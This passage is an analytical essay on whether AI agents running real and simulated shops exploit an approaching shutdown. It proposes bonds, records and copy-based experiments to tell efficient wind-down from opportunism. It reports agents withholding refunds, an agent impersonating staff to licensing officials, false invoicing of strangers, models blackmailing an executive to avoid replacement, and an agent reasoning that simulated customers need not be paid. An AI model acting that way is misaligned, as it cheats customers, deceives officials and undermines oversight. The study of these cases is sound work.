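These sellers were also poor at maximizing profit, which makes their restraint hard to interpret. Buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, so a bad rating never lost anyone a sale. A seller that realized this could have made $54 a round by spending its whole budget on counterfeits, compared with $16 from honest high-quality goods. The average seller made about $12, and only 46 of the 357 units sold in a typical run were counterfeit. The sellers may have been fairly honest, they may have believed the claim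 in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, or they may have calculated badly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might find the $54 strategy.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to their goods. A seller who warranted a claim of high quality put $8 at stake. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. If *p* is the chance that a cheated buyer makes a challenge, a warranted counterfeit earns the seller

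$$6 - 8p$$

dollars on average. That is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever *p* is above one quarter.

With warrants available, the average number of counterfeits fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

The bond test is whether a bond shrinks the drop near the end. A warrant is a kind of bond, but these figures are totals over all ten rounds, so they don't test this. A warrant that prevented cheating only in the early rounds could produce the same totals.

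It is also unclear why the warrants worked, since sellers didn't have to use them. According to the paper's own analysis, a dishonest seller could leave the warrant off, sell the goods anyway and keep the $6. Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid goods without a warrant. The instructions may also have influenced sellers, because they included a worked example of a cheat losing money.

The size of the effect varied widely between settings. In three further versions, sellers could exchange messages and received bad financial news at the start.

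| Average counterfeits per run | Without warrants | With warrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages or bad news | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Sellers cheated less with warrants in all four settings, although the difference in the price war is too small to be meaningful. But cheating without warrants varied more between settings than it changed with warrants in any of them. It was far lower when sellers could exchange messages, even though the bad news was meant to tempt them to cheat. In the runs with the hypothetical questions, which also had no warrants, sellers listed about 132 counterfeits, nearly three times the 45.8 in the table. Each setting had only five runs, and the number of counterfeits varied widely from run to run. The experiment supports the claim that a forfeitable stake can reduce cheating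 by AI sellers, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much. It also doesn't show that the end of the market made them cheat more.

### A refund near the end of a run

In June 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported a case that fits the last-period argument more closely. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, skipped a refund in a simulated business because too little time was left for a damaged reputation to matter.

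Refusing a refund that is due is never efficient wind-down, and here the agent also stated an opportunistic reason for refusing. An observer would usually have to guess at a human shopkeeper's reason.

The case does not show that the approaching end made refusals more common. Agents in these simulations have also withheld refunds earlier in a run, with plenty of trading left. Those refusals may be just as dishonest, but they aren't horizon effects. An agent that refuses 30 of every 100 valid refund requests both in the middle of the year and in the last month has no horizon response, even if it cites the closing date in every last-month refusal where it once gave some other excuse. If refusals rise from 5 to 30 per 100, the date probably matters. One refusal with a revealing explanation is good evidence of how the agent reasoned on that occasion, but finding a horizon response requires comparing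 the refusal rates at both times.

### An agent that got the date wrong

Agents can also respond to an end date that exists only in their own notes. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The shop could list up to 50 products and held no stock, because it ordered each item from a supplier after a customer bought it. On day 282, an agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation. It stopped filling vacant product slots, although 83 days remained, and noticed the mistake only after day 285.

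This mistake is useful because it separates an agent's belief about how long it has left from everything else that changes when a business closes. When a real shop is about to shut, its shelves may empty because suppliers demand cash, staff look for other jobs or customers drift away. This shop wasn't about to close on day 285, and its customers kept buying and its suppliers kept delivering, so the agent most likely stopped because of its belief. Passing day 285 then worked like a lease extension, since the agent learned it had 80 more days.

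Leaving a slot vacant also breaks no promise. The agent seems to have attempted an efficient wind-down using the wrong date, and the simulation's rules let us check whether its decision would have made sense with the right one. A new product starts at 20 percent of full visibility, reaches 100 percent after 14 days, and then slowly fades. In its first three days, it gets less exposure than a fully visible product gets in one day. Over the 83 days that were actually left, it would get about as much as a fully visible product gets in 61 days. Believing that three days were left therefore made a new product look about one seventieth as valuable as it was.

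Even with three days left, though, stopping would not quite have been the best choice. Listing a product required no stock, and orders placed before the end still went through afterward and counted toward the score, so a new product could have been expected to earn a little. Leaving the slots empty saved the agent only effort, which was not part of the score.

One run out of 48 is only anecdotal evidence, and this model tended to become less active anyway. In the same setup, it acted in 62 percent of decision periods in the first quarter of the year and 37 percent in the last. The evidence linking the vacant slots to the date is that the agent wrote down the wrong date and stopped at about the same time.

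Other agents in the study wound down for reasons other than an approaching end. One using Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. Another, using Claude Opus 4.8, wrongly concluded that offering fewer products would bring more customers to each one it kept. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. An investigator with records of only the last six weeks would see a nearly empty shop and could easily mistake the result of this error for preparation to close.

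A fall in profit near the end could also be seasonal, because every run covers the same year of customer demand, from June to May, and so ends in spring. The human participants whom Shi and colleagues recruited for comparison had their highest profits in winter, and the winter gains of some of the best agents faded in spring. Starting some runs in December would separate the effect of the season from that of the approaching end date. Agents' activity showed no common pattern in the final two months. Those using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became less active, while those using Kimi K2.6 became more active.

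### The same company with 50 days or 500

The most direct test is to give the same model two different horizons, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) came close to doing this. Its agents managed a fictional software company that began with $1 million and no customers, and they were scored on the cash left after 500 days. In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents to maximize cash over 50 days instead.

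No model finished the 50 days with more than its starting $1 million. This result is weak evidence about wind-down, because cash is the only outcome reported. In this simulation, spending on research and on attracting customers can take weeks to pay off. An agent that recognized this and spent very little could finish slightly below $1 million, and so could one that spent heavily and earned most of it back. To tell whether the end date changed the agents' behavior, researchers would need to compare what the agents spent money on. If an agent cuts research by day 40 of a 50-day run but not by day 40 of a 500-day run, the earlier end date is the likely reason.

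One agent's published work shows what such a comparison might find. On day 469 of its most successful 500-day run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast the company's cash through the final weeks. The program's plan cut weekly spending on operations, such as customer support, from $35,000 to $7,000 over five weeks. On the agent's middle forecast, the company would lose only about a fifth of its customers in that time, so most of the cut was not a response to having fewer customers.

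Part of this cut in support could be efficient, because a company that won't exist next month gains nothing by keeping customers from canceling then. But customers who have already paid for the current month still need help, and the cut gives them worse service.

The plan's treatment of product quality raises the same question more sharply. It moved the product to a cheaper AI model for one week, which the agent estimated would save about $130,000 in computing costs. Only 325 customers were due to pay that week, and the agent assumed that 92 percent of them would cancel. The other 6,000 or so customers had already paid or would pay later, so they would receive the weaker product without an immediate chance to cancel. Because customers paid every 30 days, none of the 325 would have paid again before the simulation ended.

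Whether this is opportunism depends on what the company had promised its customers. The simulation represents the product by a numerical quality score, so the plan can't be compared with an advertised standard or service agreement. If the company had sold customers access to the better model for a full month, the week of worse service would be a breach. If it had promised no particular quality, the same week, with the same spending figures, would harm customers without breaking a promise.

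The plan also had little effect on the result. The company had $12.59 million on day 469 and finished with $12.63 million, so the agent was planning how to earn about $43,000 more. Agents that optimize this closely may respond to an end date even when they have little to gain, and their responses could be too small to notice in a company's total cash.

Some of the other companies had stopped serving customers well before the end. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best run, the company had no customers by day 420 but still finished with $11.3 million. The agent may have deliberately begun winding down early, or it may have lost its customers and protected its remaining cash. Selection also complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues based their analysis of behavior on each model's best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. The final weeks they describe therefore come from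 companies that survived, much as company records include a last year in office only for executives who lasted that long.

### Exploiting an end and resisting it

Some agents in these experiments exploited the end date or planned around it, but none tried to change it. An agent can also try to delay or prevent its end. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's email, where the models could discover that an executive planned to replace them. Models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail him.

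Exploiting a shutdown and resisting it need separate tests because the same information affects them differently. If an agent learns that nothing can prevent or delay its shutdown, it has less reason to resist and more reason to exploit the time left. If it learns that good work might earn an extension, it has a reason to pay refunds, but also a reason to make its work look better than it is. An agent that doesn't care whether it continues would pass a test for resistance but might still keep the customers' money on the last day.

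## Examining an AI-run organization before shutdown

AI agents already make the day-to-day decisions in a few real businesses, but the best known of these have not closed. By August 2025, agents were managing seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses, including Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, picks the shop's goods and sets the prices. The goods have included tote bags, table games and books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna began with $100,000 and had about $60,000 left by September, according to a reporter's account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

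The other is a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in mid-November that the café has fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. The café was still open then, the shop was open in September, and neither seems to have closed since.

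The AI-run businesses that have ended were mostly short experiments. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, 15 businesses had $1,000 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that they ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026, and that each lost between $18 and $503.

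Giving every business the same deadline helps because the deadline then doesn't depend on performance. But all 15 businesses had the same 77 hours, so there is no agent with a distant deadline to compare them with. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business on average, by spending little on advertising and selling nothing. Someone who checked its businesses only on the last day would have found them idle and might have thought they were winding down, although they had hardly traded on the other days either.

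### Whose horizon ends

When the owner of a small shop retires and closes it, her job and the business end together. In an AI-run shop, the running copy of the model, the model version, the shop and its owner can each have a different end date. A copy may last only until it finishes a task or fills its working memory. Another copy then carries on from its notes.

Andon Labs has already replaced one model without closing the business it ran. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said the Stockholm café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company then gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The San Francisco shop ran on three versions of Claude between early March and late June.

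Whether a wind-down decision is efficient depends on which of these is ending. For example, the freezer might break 30 days before an end date, when the $900 repair needs 45 days to pay for itself.

| What ends in 30 days | Is the repair worth making? |
| --- | --- |
| The running copy, which another copy replaces | Yes, if the shop will keep using the freezer |
| The model version | Yes, for the same reason |
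| The shop, and the freezer goes to the dump | No |
| The shop, but the owner moves the freezer to another shop | Yes, if that shop uses it for more than 15 days |
| The owner's involvement, because a buyer takes over the shop | Yes, though the seller gains only if the price reflects the repair |

If Gemini had left a freezer broken because its own time at the café was ending, it would have been neglecting a business that still needed the freezer. A refund remains due in every case, because the shop or its owner owes it, not the copy of the model that handled the complaint.

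Which ending affects an agent's choices depends on its goal. An agent told to maximize the bank balance on December 31 has a reason to ignore January, even if the shop will stay open for years. One trying to build a lasting business has a reason to repair the freezer an hour before its own copy stops running. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days into the San Francisco project, the shop's agent argued that curiosity about AI would not sustain a three-year lease, so it was reasoning about a period much longer than any model version lasted there. The post is only what the agent wrote for readers, but it suggests that an agent need not see a model replacement as an ending, or behave as if one were near.

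The owner may also want something other than profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes the store lead, Felix Johnson, as saying, "We're not pushing sales." If Andon Labs values what it learns from the shop, the joint rule has to count that benefit. Ordering a new product in the last week might lose $200 and still be worthwhile, because it shows how the agent deals with a new supplier. Shortening the opening hours would save wages but might reduce what Andon Labs learns from the experiment.

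Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share the work. Anthropic describes a small office shop in which one agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and another, Claudius, needed its approval for financial decisions. In such a shop, the chief executive might know about a closure while the agent answering customers did not. If that agent kept promising refunds that the chief executive refused to approve, the organization would mislead customers even though neither agent had deliberately lied. People also do much of the work. The clerk in San Francisco told a reporter that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests, so an observer has to check who made each cut before attributing it to the AI.

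### A shop with 60 days' notice

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop and the owner announces that the shop will close in 60 days. The agent then orders less stock, leaves a freezer unrepaired, delays refunds, keeps selling gift cards that the shop cannot honor, and hands over incomplete accounts. Each of these actions has several possible explanations, though together they might look like looting.

| Conduct | Explanations that remain possible | Records that would decide |
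| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering less stock | Wind-down, falling sales, an error about the date | Orders, dated sales forecasts, the agent's notes |
| Leaving the freezer unrepaired | Wind-down, lack of cash, cheating the freezer's buyer | Date of the fault, bank balance, terms of any sale |
| Delaying refunds | Opportunism, lack of cash, forgotten requests | Refunds due, bank balance, past payment times |
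| Selling gift cards | Opportunism, ignorance of the closure, a forecast that proved wrong | Date the agent learned of the closure, forecasts of cash and debts |
| Handing over incomplete accounts | Concealment, lost memory, records nobody needed | Bank records, the pattern of missing entries |

**Stock.** A pack of 100 candles costs the shop $400. At $6 a candle, the shop must sell 67 to recover its money, which takes about 47 days at 10 a week. The agent should therefore buy another pack with 60 days left but not with 40. If it stopped ordering the day it got the notice, it gave up some profit. If orders began to fall a month before anyone mentioned closing, the notice can't be the cause, and the sales figures may show that customers were already leaving.

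An AI can also order badly for reasons unrelated to a shutdown. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, noted that in the café's first weeks Mona had ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona forgot it. A similar lapse in the invented shop could leave the shelves bare or fill a room with candles.

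If the freezer broke on the day of the notice, the repair was still worth making, so declining it was not efficient wind-down unless the shop lacked the cash or the agent had the wrong closing date. If the freezer broke 40 days before closing and was going to the dump, leaving it broken was sensible. If the agent had promised a buyer a working freezer, it should have either made the repair or told the buyer about the fault and renegotiated the price.

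Wind-down can't explain late refunds, since the shop owes the money. Suppose the shop used to pay refunds in three days and now takes 25, with $1,400 owed to customers. If it has $9,000 in the bank and is paying its suppliers within two days, lack of cash isn't the reason either. If it has $300 and has paid nobody, the delay may just be another effect of failing sales. An agent could also lose track of the requests. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot a policy it had written itself, then dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

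To rule out forgetting, an observer could check whether the agent reread the refund request shortly before deciding what to pay. The observer could also check whether the agent missed only refunds. If it paid every supplier's invoice but missed every customer's refund, forgetting would be a less likely explanation, though the shop's software could cause the same pattern by sending reminders for invoices but not for refund requests.

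The forecasts matter most for gift cards. Suppose customers hold $3,000 in unspent cards. On the day of the notice, the agent forecasts that the shop will have $5,000 left at closing after paying its other debts, enough to refund every card. The agent has a reasonable case for selling a few more, provided it tells buyers the closing date. Twenty-five days later, an unexpected bill reduces the forecast to $500. If the agent sells more cards after that without setting the money aside, it is taking payment for something it expects not to provide.

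Those two periods look the same in the final accounts alone, since all the cards ended up worthless. A dated forecast shows whether the agent made an honest mistake or knew that customers would lose their money. The observer should also check whether the agent actively sold the cards, because checkout software might have offered them automatically. Failing to switch them off is still a breach if the agent was responsible for the checkout and knew about the problem, but it is a weaker sign of intent than writing a new advertisement for gift cards in the final week.

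**Accounts.** Saving effort is a weak explanation for gaps in an AI agent's records, because an agent can usually export them with little effort, while a person may sensibly skip two days of paperwork that nobody will read. Suppose 100 of the shop's 2,000 entries are missing. Refunds make up a tenth of all entries, so about 10 of the missing ones should be refunds if the gaps are random. If 60 are refunds, the loss was selective. The agent could have caused it, or a fault in the program that recorded refunds could have. The bank's and card processor's copies would show what the missing entries contained, and the file's edit history might show who deleted them.

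The five items are not independent evidence, because one cause can produce several of them. A shop that runs out of money will order less, postpone repairs and pay refunds late. An observer should find out when the money ran out before counting the problems that followed.

### Records to make before the notice

Most of those records are easy to keep but hard to reconstruct later, so the observer should set them up while the shop is doing well. The most useful is a wind-down plan that lists each regular expense and the number of days before closing when it stops being worthwhile. In the invented shop, the plan would allow the agent to stop ordering packs of candles 47 days before closing and to refuse the freezer repair 45 days before. A cut made much earlier than the plan allows needs another explanation.

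The plan should come with a list of obligations, including refunds, gift cards, wages, deposits, warranties and any promise to the buyer of the equipment. The agent can draft the list, but somebody else should check it against contracts and customer messages, because an agent that intended to keep the gift-card money could leave gift cards off. The plan, the list and the agent's weekly forecasts should go into storage that the agent can't edit. New obligations will arise after the notice and must be added to the list.

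One large advantage of studying AI agents rather than chief executives is that an observer can keep everything an agent reads and search it for the first mention of closing. That mention may come before the formal notice, for example if the landlord emailed about the lease two weeks earlier. The search won't catch an agent that worked out from the bank balance that the shop couldn't last, so the observer also has to look for guesses about closure in the agent's notes.

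Once the date is settled, the observer can compare conduct before and after it. The earlier record must be long enough for this comparison, because AI agents often do things that look like last-minute misconduct when no end is near. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the alcohol licensing department. After being told to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name. Nobody had announced that the café would close. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Claude Opus 5 made more money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business than any model the company had then tested, and that the company said the model also lied and refused to pay refunds. If such a model refuses refunds in a shop's last week, the observer needs to know whether it paid them before.

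Inactivity needs a baseline too. Almost all of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Someone who looked only at the end might have taken a long sleep for a response to the deadline.

When an observer compares one shop only with its own past, a difference could also come from the season, the news of the closure or changes in customers' behavior. Comparing it with a second AI-run shop that stays open helps account for the season. If an owner is closing several shops, giving a randomly chosen half of them 60 days' notice and the rest 30 would help account for the other two. During the 30 days when only half the agents have been told, the observer can compare shops that are equally close to closing but differ in whether the agent expects it. The owner would have to make sure that withholding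 the date didn't leave staff or customers worse off.

### Running copies with different end dates

An observer can copy a software agent, its notes and the shop's accounts on a given day and let each copy continue in a simulation, which can't be done with a human manager. Andon Labs has begun to do something similar with real situations. After an AI radio host played a listener's request for a marching song associated with the Nazi-era German army, the company replayed the request 25 times to each of four models. Petersson reported that Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

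For the closing shop, the observer would make four equal groups of copies of the agent. Two groups would be told that the shop closes in 60 days, and two that it closes in three years. In each pair, one group would have a bond at stake. All four groups would meet the same customers over the same 60 simulated days. Suppose the results are as follows, where restocking means the percentage of empty shelves that the agent fills within a week.

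| Percent | End three years away | End 60 days away | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds paid, no bond | 96 | 70 | 26 |
| Refunds paid, bond | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| Shelves restocked, no bond | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Shelves restocked, bond | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Refunds drop by 26 percentage points without a bond at stake and by 2 with one, so the bond test estimates that the bond prevents 24 points of opportunism. Restocking falls twice as far as refunds do without a bond, but it falls by the same amount with one, as one would expect if the agents are sensibly running down their stock. If the observer had combined refunds and restocking into one performance score, the larger and probably harmless change in restocking would have dominated it.

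This works only if the bond matters to the agent, and an AI agent doesn't own any money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a business for a year, scores agents on their final bank balance. If a copy of the agent is trying to maximize that balance and the forfeit falls due a week after the balance is counted, the bond gives it no extra reason to pay refunds, so the score must include the forfeit. A deposit from the owner would protect customers either way, but an opportunistic agent that is indifferent to the owner's later losses would still refuse refunds, and its refusals would look like something other than opportunism.

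Merely describing a bond reminds the agent about refunds, so the copies without a bond should read the same list of obligations and the same explanation of how claims work, with the forfeit set at zero. Otherwise some of the 24 points may come from the reminder.

Measuring such a difference takes a fair number of runs. The observer should count runs rather than customers, because a copy that writes "no more refunds" in its notes may then turn down 30 customers as a result of that one decision. Suppose the share of refunds paid varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 runs in each group, the 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. With five runs, the number that Vending-Bench 2 averages for each model, the margin is about 26 points, and the observer couldn't be confident that the bond had any effect.

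### How often a warning sign is right

Most observers won't have hundreds of copies. They will have a warning sign, such as late refunds, and will want to know how much to read into it. Suppose 10 percent of closures involve opportunism, and late refunds appear in 80 percent of those and in 30 percent of the others. Among 1,000 closures the numbers would be

| | Refunds late | Refunds on time | Total |
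| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunism | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No opportunism | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| **Total** | **350** | **650** | **1,000** |

The chance that a flagged closure is opportunistic is therefore

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.80}{0.10\times 0.80+0.90\times 0.30}=\frac{80}{350}\approx 23\%$$

More than three quarters of the flagged shops did nothing opportunistic, even though the sign is much more common among opportunistic shops. Timely refunds are more informative, because only 20 of the 650 closures that had them, or 3 percent, involved opportunism.

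Reducing false alarms makes a flag much more reliable than catching more opportunistic closures does. Even if late refunds appeared in every opportunistic closure, only 27 percent of flagged closures would be opportunistic. Suppose instead that the observer flags only shops that paid refunds late while they had plenty of cash and had recently reread the requests. If this pattern appears in 80 percent of opportunistic closures but only 3 percent of the rest, 75 percent of flagged closures would be opportunistic. Checking bank balances and logs therefore helps mainly by ruling out innocent closures.

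A second warning sign with the same error rates would raise the probability from 23 percent to 44 percent, but only if the two signs were independent within each group. Late refunds and unpaid repairs often have the same cause, a lack of cash, and a second sign that always appears with the first adds no information.

The assumed 10 percent starting probability of opportunism matters as much as the quality of the sign, and nobody has measured it for AI-run organizations. Tests with copies could improve the guess. If they showed that a particular model withholds refunds near a known end, an observer might start from 40 percent for shops run by that model, and the probability of opportunism given late refunds would be 64 percent.

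### Closures that follow failure

An owner is more likely to shut down an AI-run business that is doing badly, so reverse causation and selection are problems here too. Andon Labs replaced Gemini at the café partly because it lost money and was easy to fool. For instance, it accepted a customer's claim to a 99 percent discount and explained how to have a barista apply it. Someone studying Gemini's last month there would find heavy losses and strange concessions that helped cause its removal. GPT-5.5 did better afterward, but comparing the two models is unreliable because Gemini was in charge during the weeks of publicity around the opening.

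In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, misconduct led to an exit. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of people's computer code. When its email provider blocked it for sending too many messages, it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. The researchers stopped the run when complaints about its spam arrived, and voided the invoices. The agent turned to invoices because its emails were no longer getting through, and its behavior caused the run to end when it did, even though the exit data show the burst of false billing immediately before the end that the last-period argument would predict.

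This kind of selection also makes warning signs less reliable. If most closed shops were short of money, perhaps 60 percent of the innocent ones would have paid refunds late. With the other numbers unchanged, only 13 percent of flagged closures would then be opportunistic.

### Agents that suspect a test

Running copies avoids that problem but creates another, because a model may notice that its customers aren't real. Claude Fable 5, which skipped a refund when a simulated business had little time left, also reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson used this example to explain why Andon Labs moved some of its tests into real businesses. An observer might learn nothing from such a refusal about how the model treats people. Other models may behave better in a test because they suspect someone is grading them.

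If suspicion lowered refunds by 10 points in all four groups of copies, it would cancel out of the bond test, but its effect could differ between groups. A shop with a sudden closing date, a deposit and a neat list of obligations looks more like an ethics test than an ordinary shop does. The copies in that group might pay 95 percent of refunds because they think somebody is watching, and the observer would mistakenly attribute this to the bond. Copying a real shop's messages into the simulation may make it more convincing. The observer can also ask some copies afterward whether they thought the shop was real, though asking during the run would make them suspicious.

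Real shops have real customers and consequences, but each situation happens only once, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". An observer would do best to use simulated copies to estimate how strongly a model responds to an end date, then check whether the same pattern appears in the few real closures available. If the copies withhold refunds and the real agents pay them, the copies were probably responding to being simulated.

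### What an agent writes about its reasons

Observers can read an AI agent's reasoning, which they can't do with a human manager. The text is sometimes revealing, but it may be a poor guide to motive, so reading it may not replace the analysis above. In one simulated run, Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer, Bonnie, that it would refund her $3.50, but didn't send the money. In its reasoning, it considered telling her that the refund was on its way, rejected this as dishonest, decided to ignore her, decided to pay because answering her emails would cost more than $3.50, and then leaned toward not paying after all. It mentioned saving money, saving time and finding cheaper suppliers so that the business could grow.

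All or none of those considerations could have affected the decision. Quoting only the line about dishonesty would make the agent look scrupulous, while quoting only the line about every dollar would make it look greedy. The agent's wish to grow the business suggests that it wasn't responding to an approaching shutdown, but that is also only one sentence among several.

The Qwen agent sent invoices to strangers who owed nothing, but its reasoning contained no admission of wrongdoing. It considered whether billing them was too aggressive, then described it as "a legitimate sales action", so an investigator looking for intent to deceive would have found a justification instead. Research has found that monitoring models' reasoning helps detect some misconduct, but that the reasoning is an incomplete record of how models reach their decisions. It is usually easier to establish what information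 an agent had than why it acted, because the logs show which messages and forecasts it had read.

### A thousand copies of one model

Running many copies of one model can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the share of refunds paid near closing varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. A thousand runs of one model will measure that model's rate precisely, but the rate could easily be 10 or 20 points from the average across models. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across ten models would estimate that average to within about 7 points. Models from one developer may have been trained in similar ways, so ten of them may amount to fewer than ten independent cases.

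Real closures can mislead in the same way. If 50 shops all use one model and it withholds refunds in the last week, a survey will find 50 dishonest closures. Fifty groups of customers lost money, which matters a great deal, but because the shops share a model, they provide close to a single observation of whether AI agents in general exploit an end date. The survey would also provide little evidence about how the same shops would behave after a switch to a new version of the model.

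Near-identical copies are still ideal for finding out what this model will do in this shop, and an owner about to close the shop doesn't need an average over all models.

### Protecting customers without knowing the motive

Someone who mainly wants to prevent harm might say that most of this inquiry is unnecessary, because customers lose the same amount whether the agent cheated them, forgot them or ran out of money. Without knowing the agent's motives, the owner can put $3,000 for the unspent gift cards and $1,400 for refunds into an account that the agent can't use, switch off gift-card sales on the day of the notice, and copy the accounts every night.

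Some owners already protect people in ways that don't require knowing the agent's motives. According to Fortune (2026), the staff at Andon Market work for Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's decisions. The 15 businesses that ran for 77 hours had to offer easy refunds. Bottleneck Labs voided the Qwen agent's invoices, which protected the recipients whether the agent was dishonest or confused about what an invoice is.

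An owner could also limit which agents know the closing date. The agent that orders stock needs the date to avoid ordering candles that nobody will buy, but the agent that pays refunds can do its job without it. Withholding the date from the refund agent would remove one reason for opportunism and still allow an efficient wind-down, as long as that agent doesn't have to answer customers who ask how long their gift cards will be valid.

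The reply is largely right for closing one shop, where the owner should set aside the refund money without waiting for proof of motive. It works less well for losses that nobody can list in advance. A refund account doesn't help a competitor whom the agent threatens in the last week, or the licensing officials who receive emails in somebody else's name.

The cause also matters if the owner plans to use the agent again. If the agent lost track of refund requests, it needs a better memory, and without one it will probably make the same mistake even when no shutdown is near. If the shop ran out of cash, the next shop needs more money. If the agent withheld refunds because the end was near, it may handle them perfectly in the next shop until the owner decides to close, so the owner couldn't use its record there to predict the problem.
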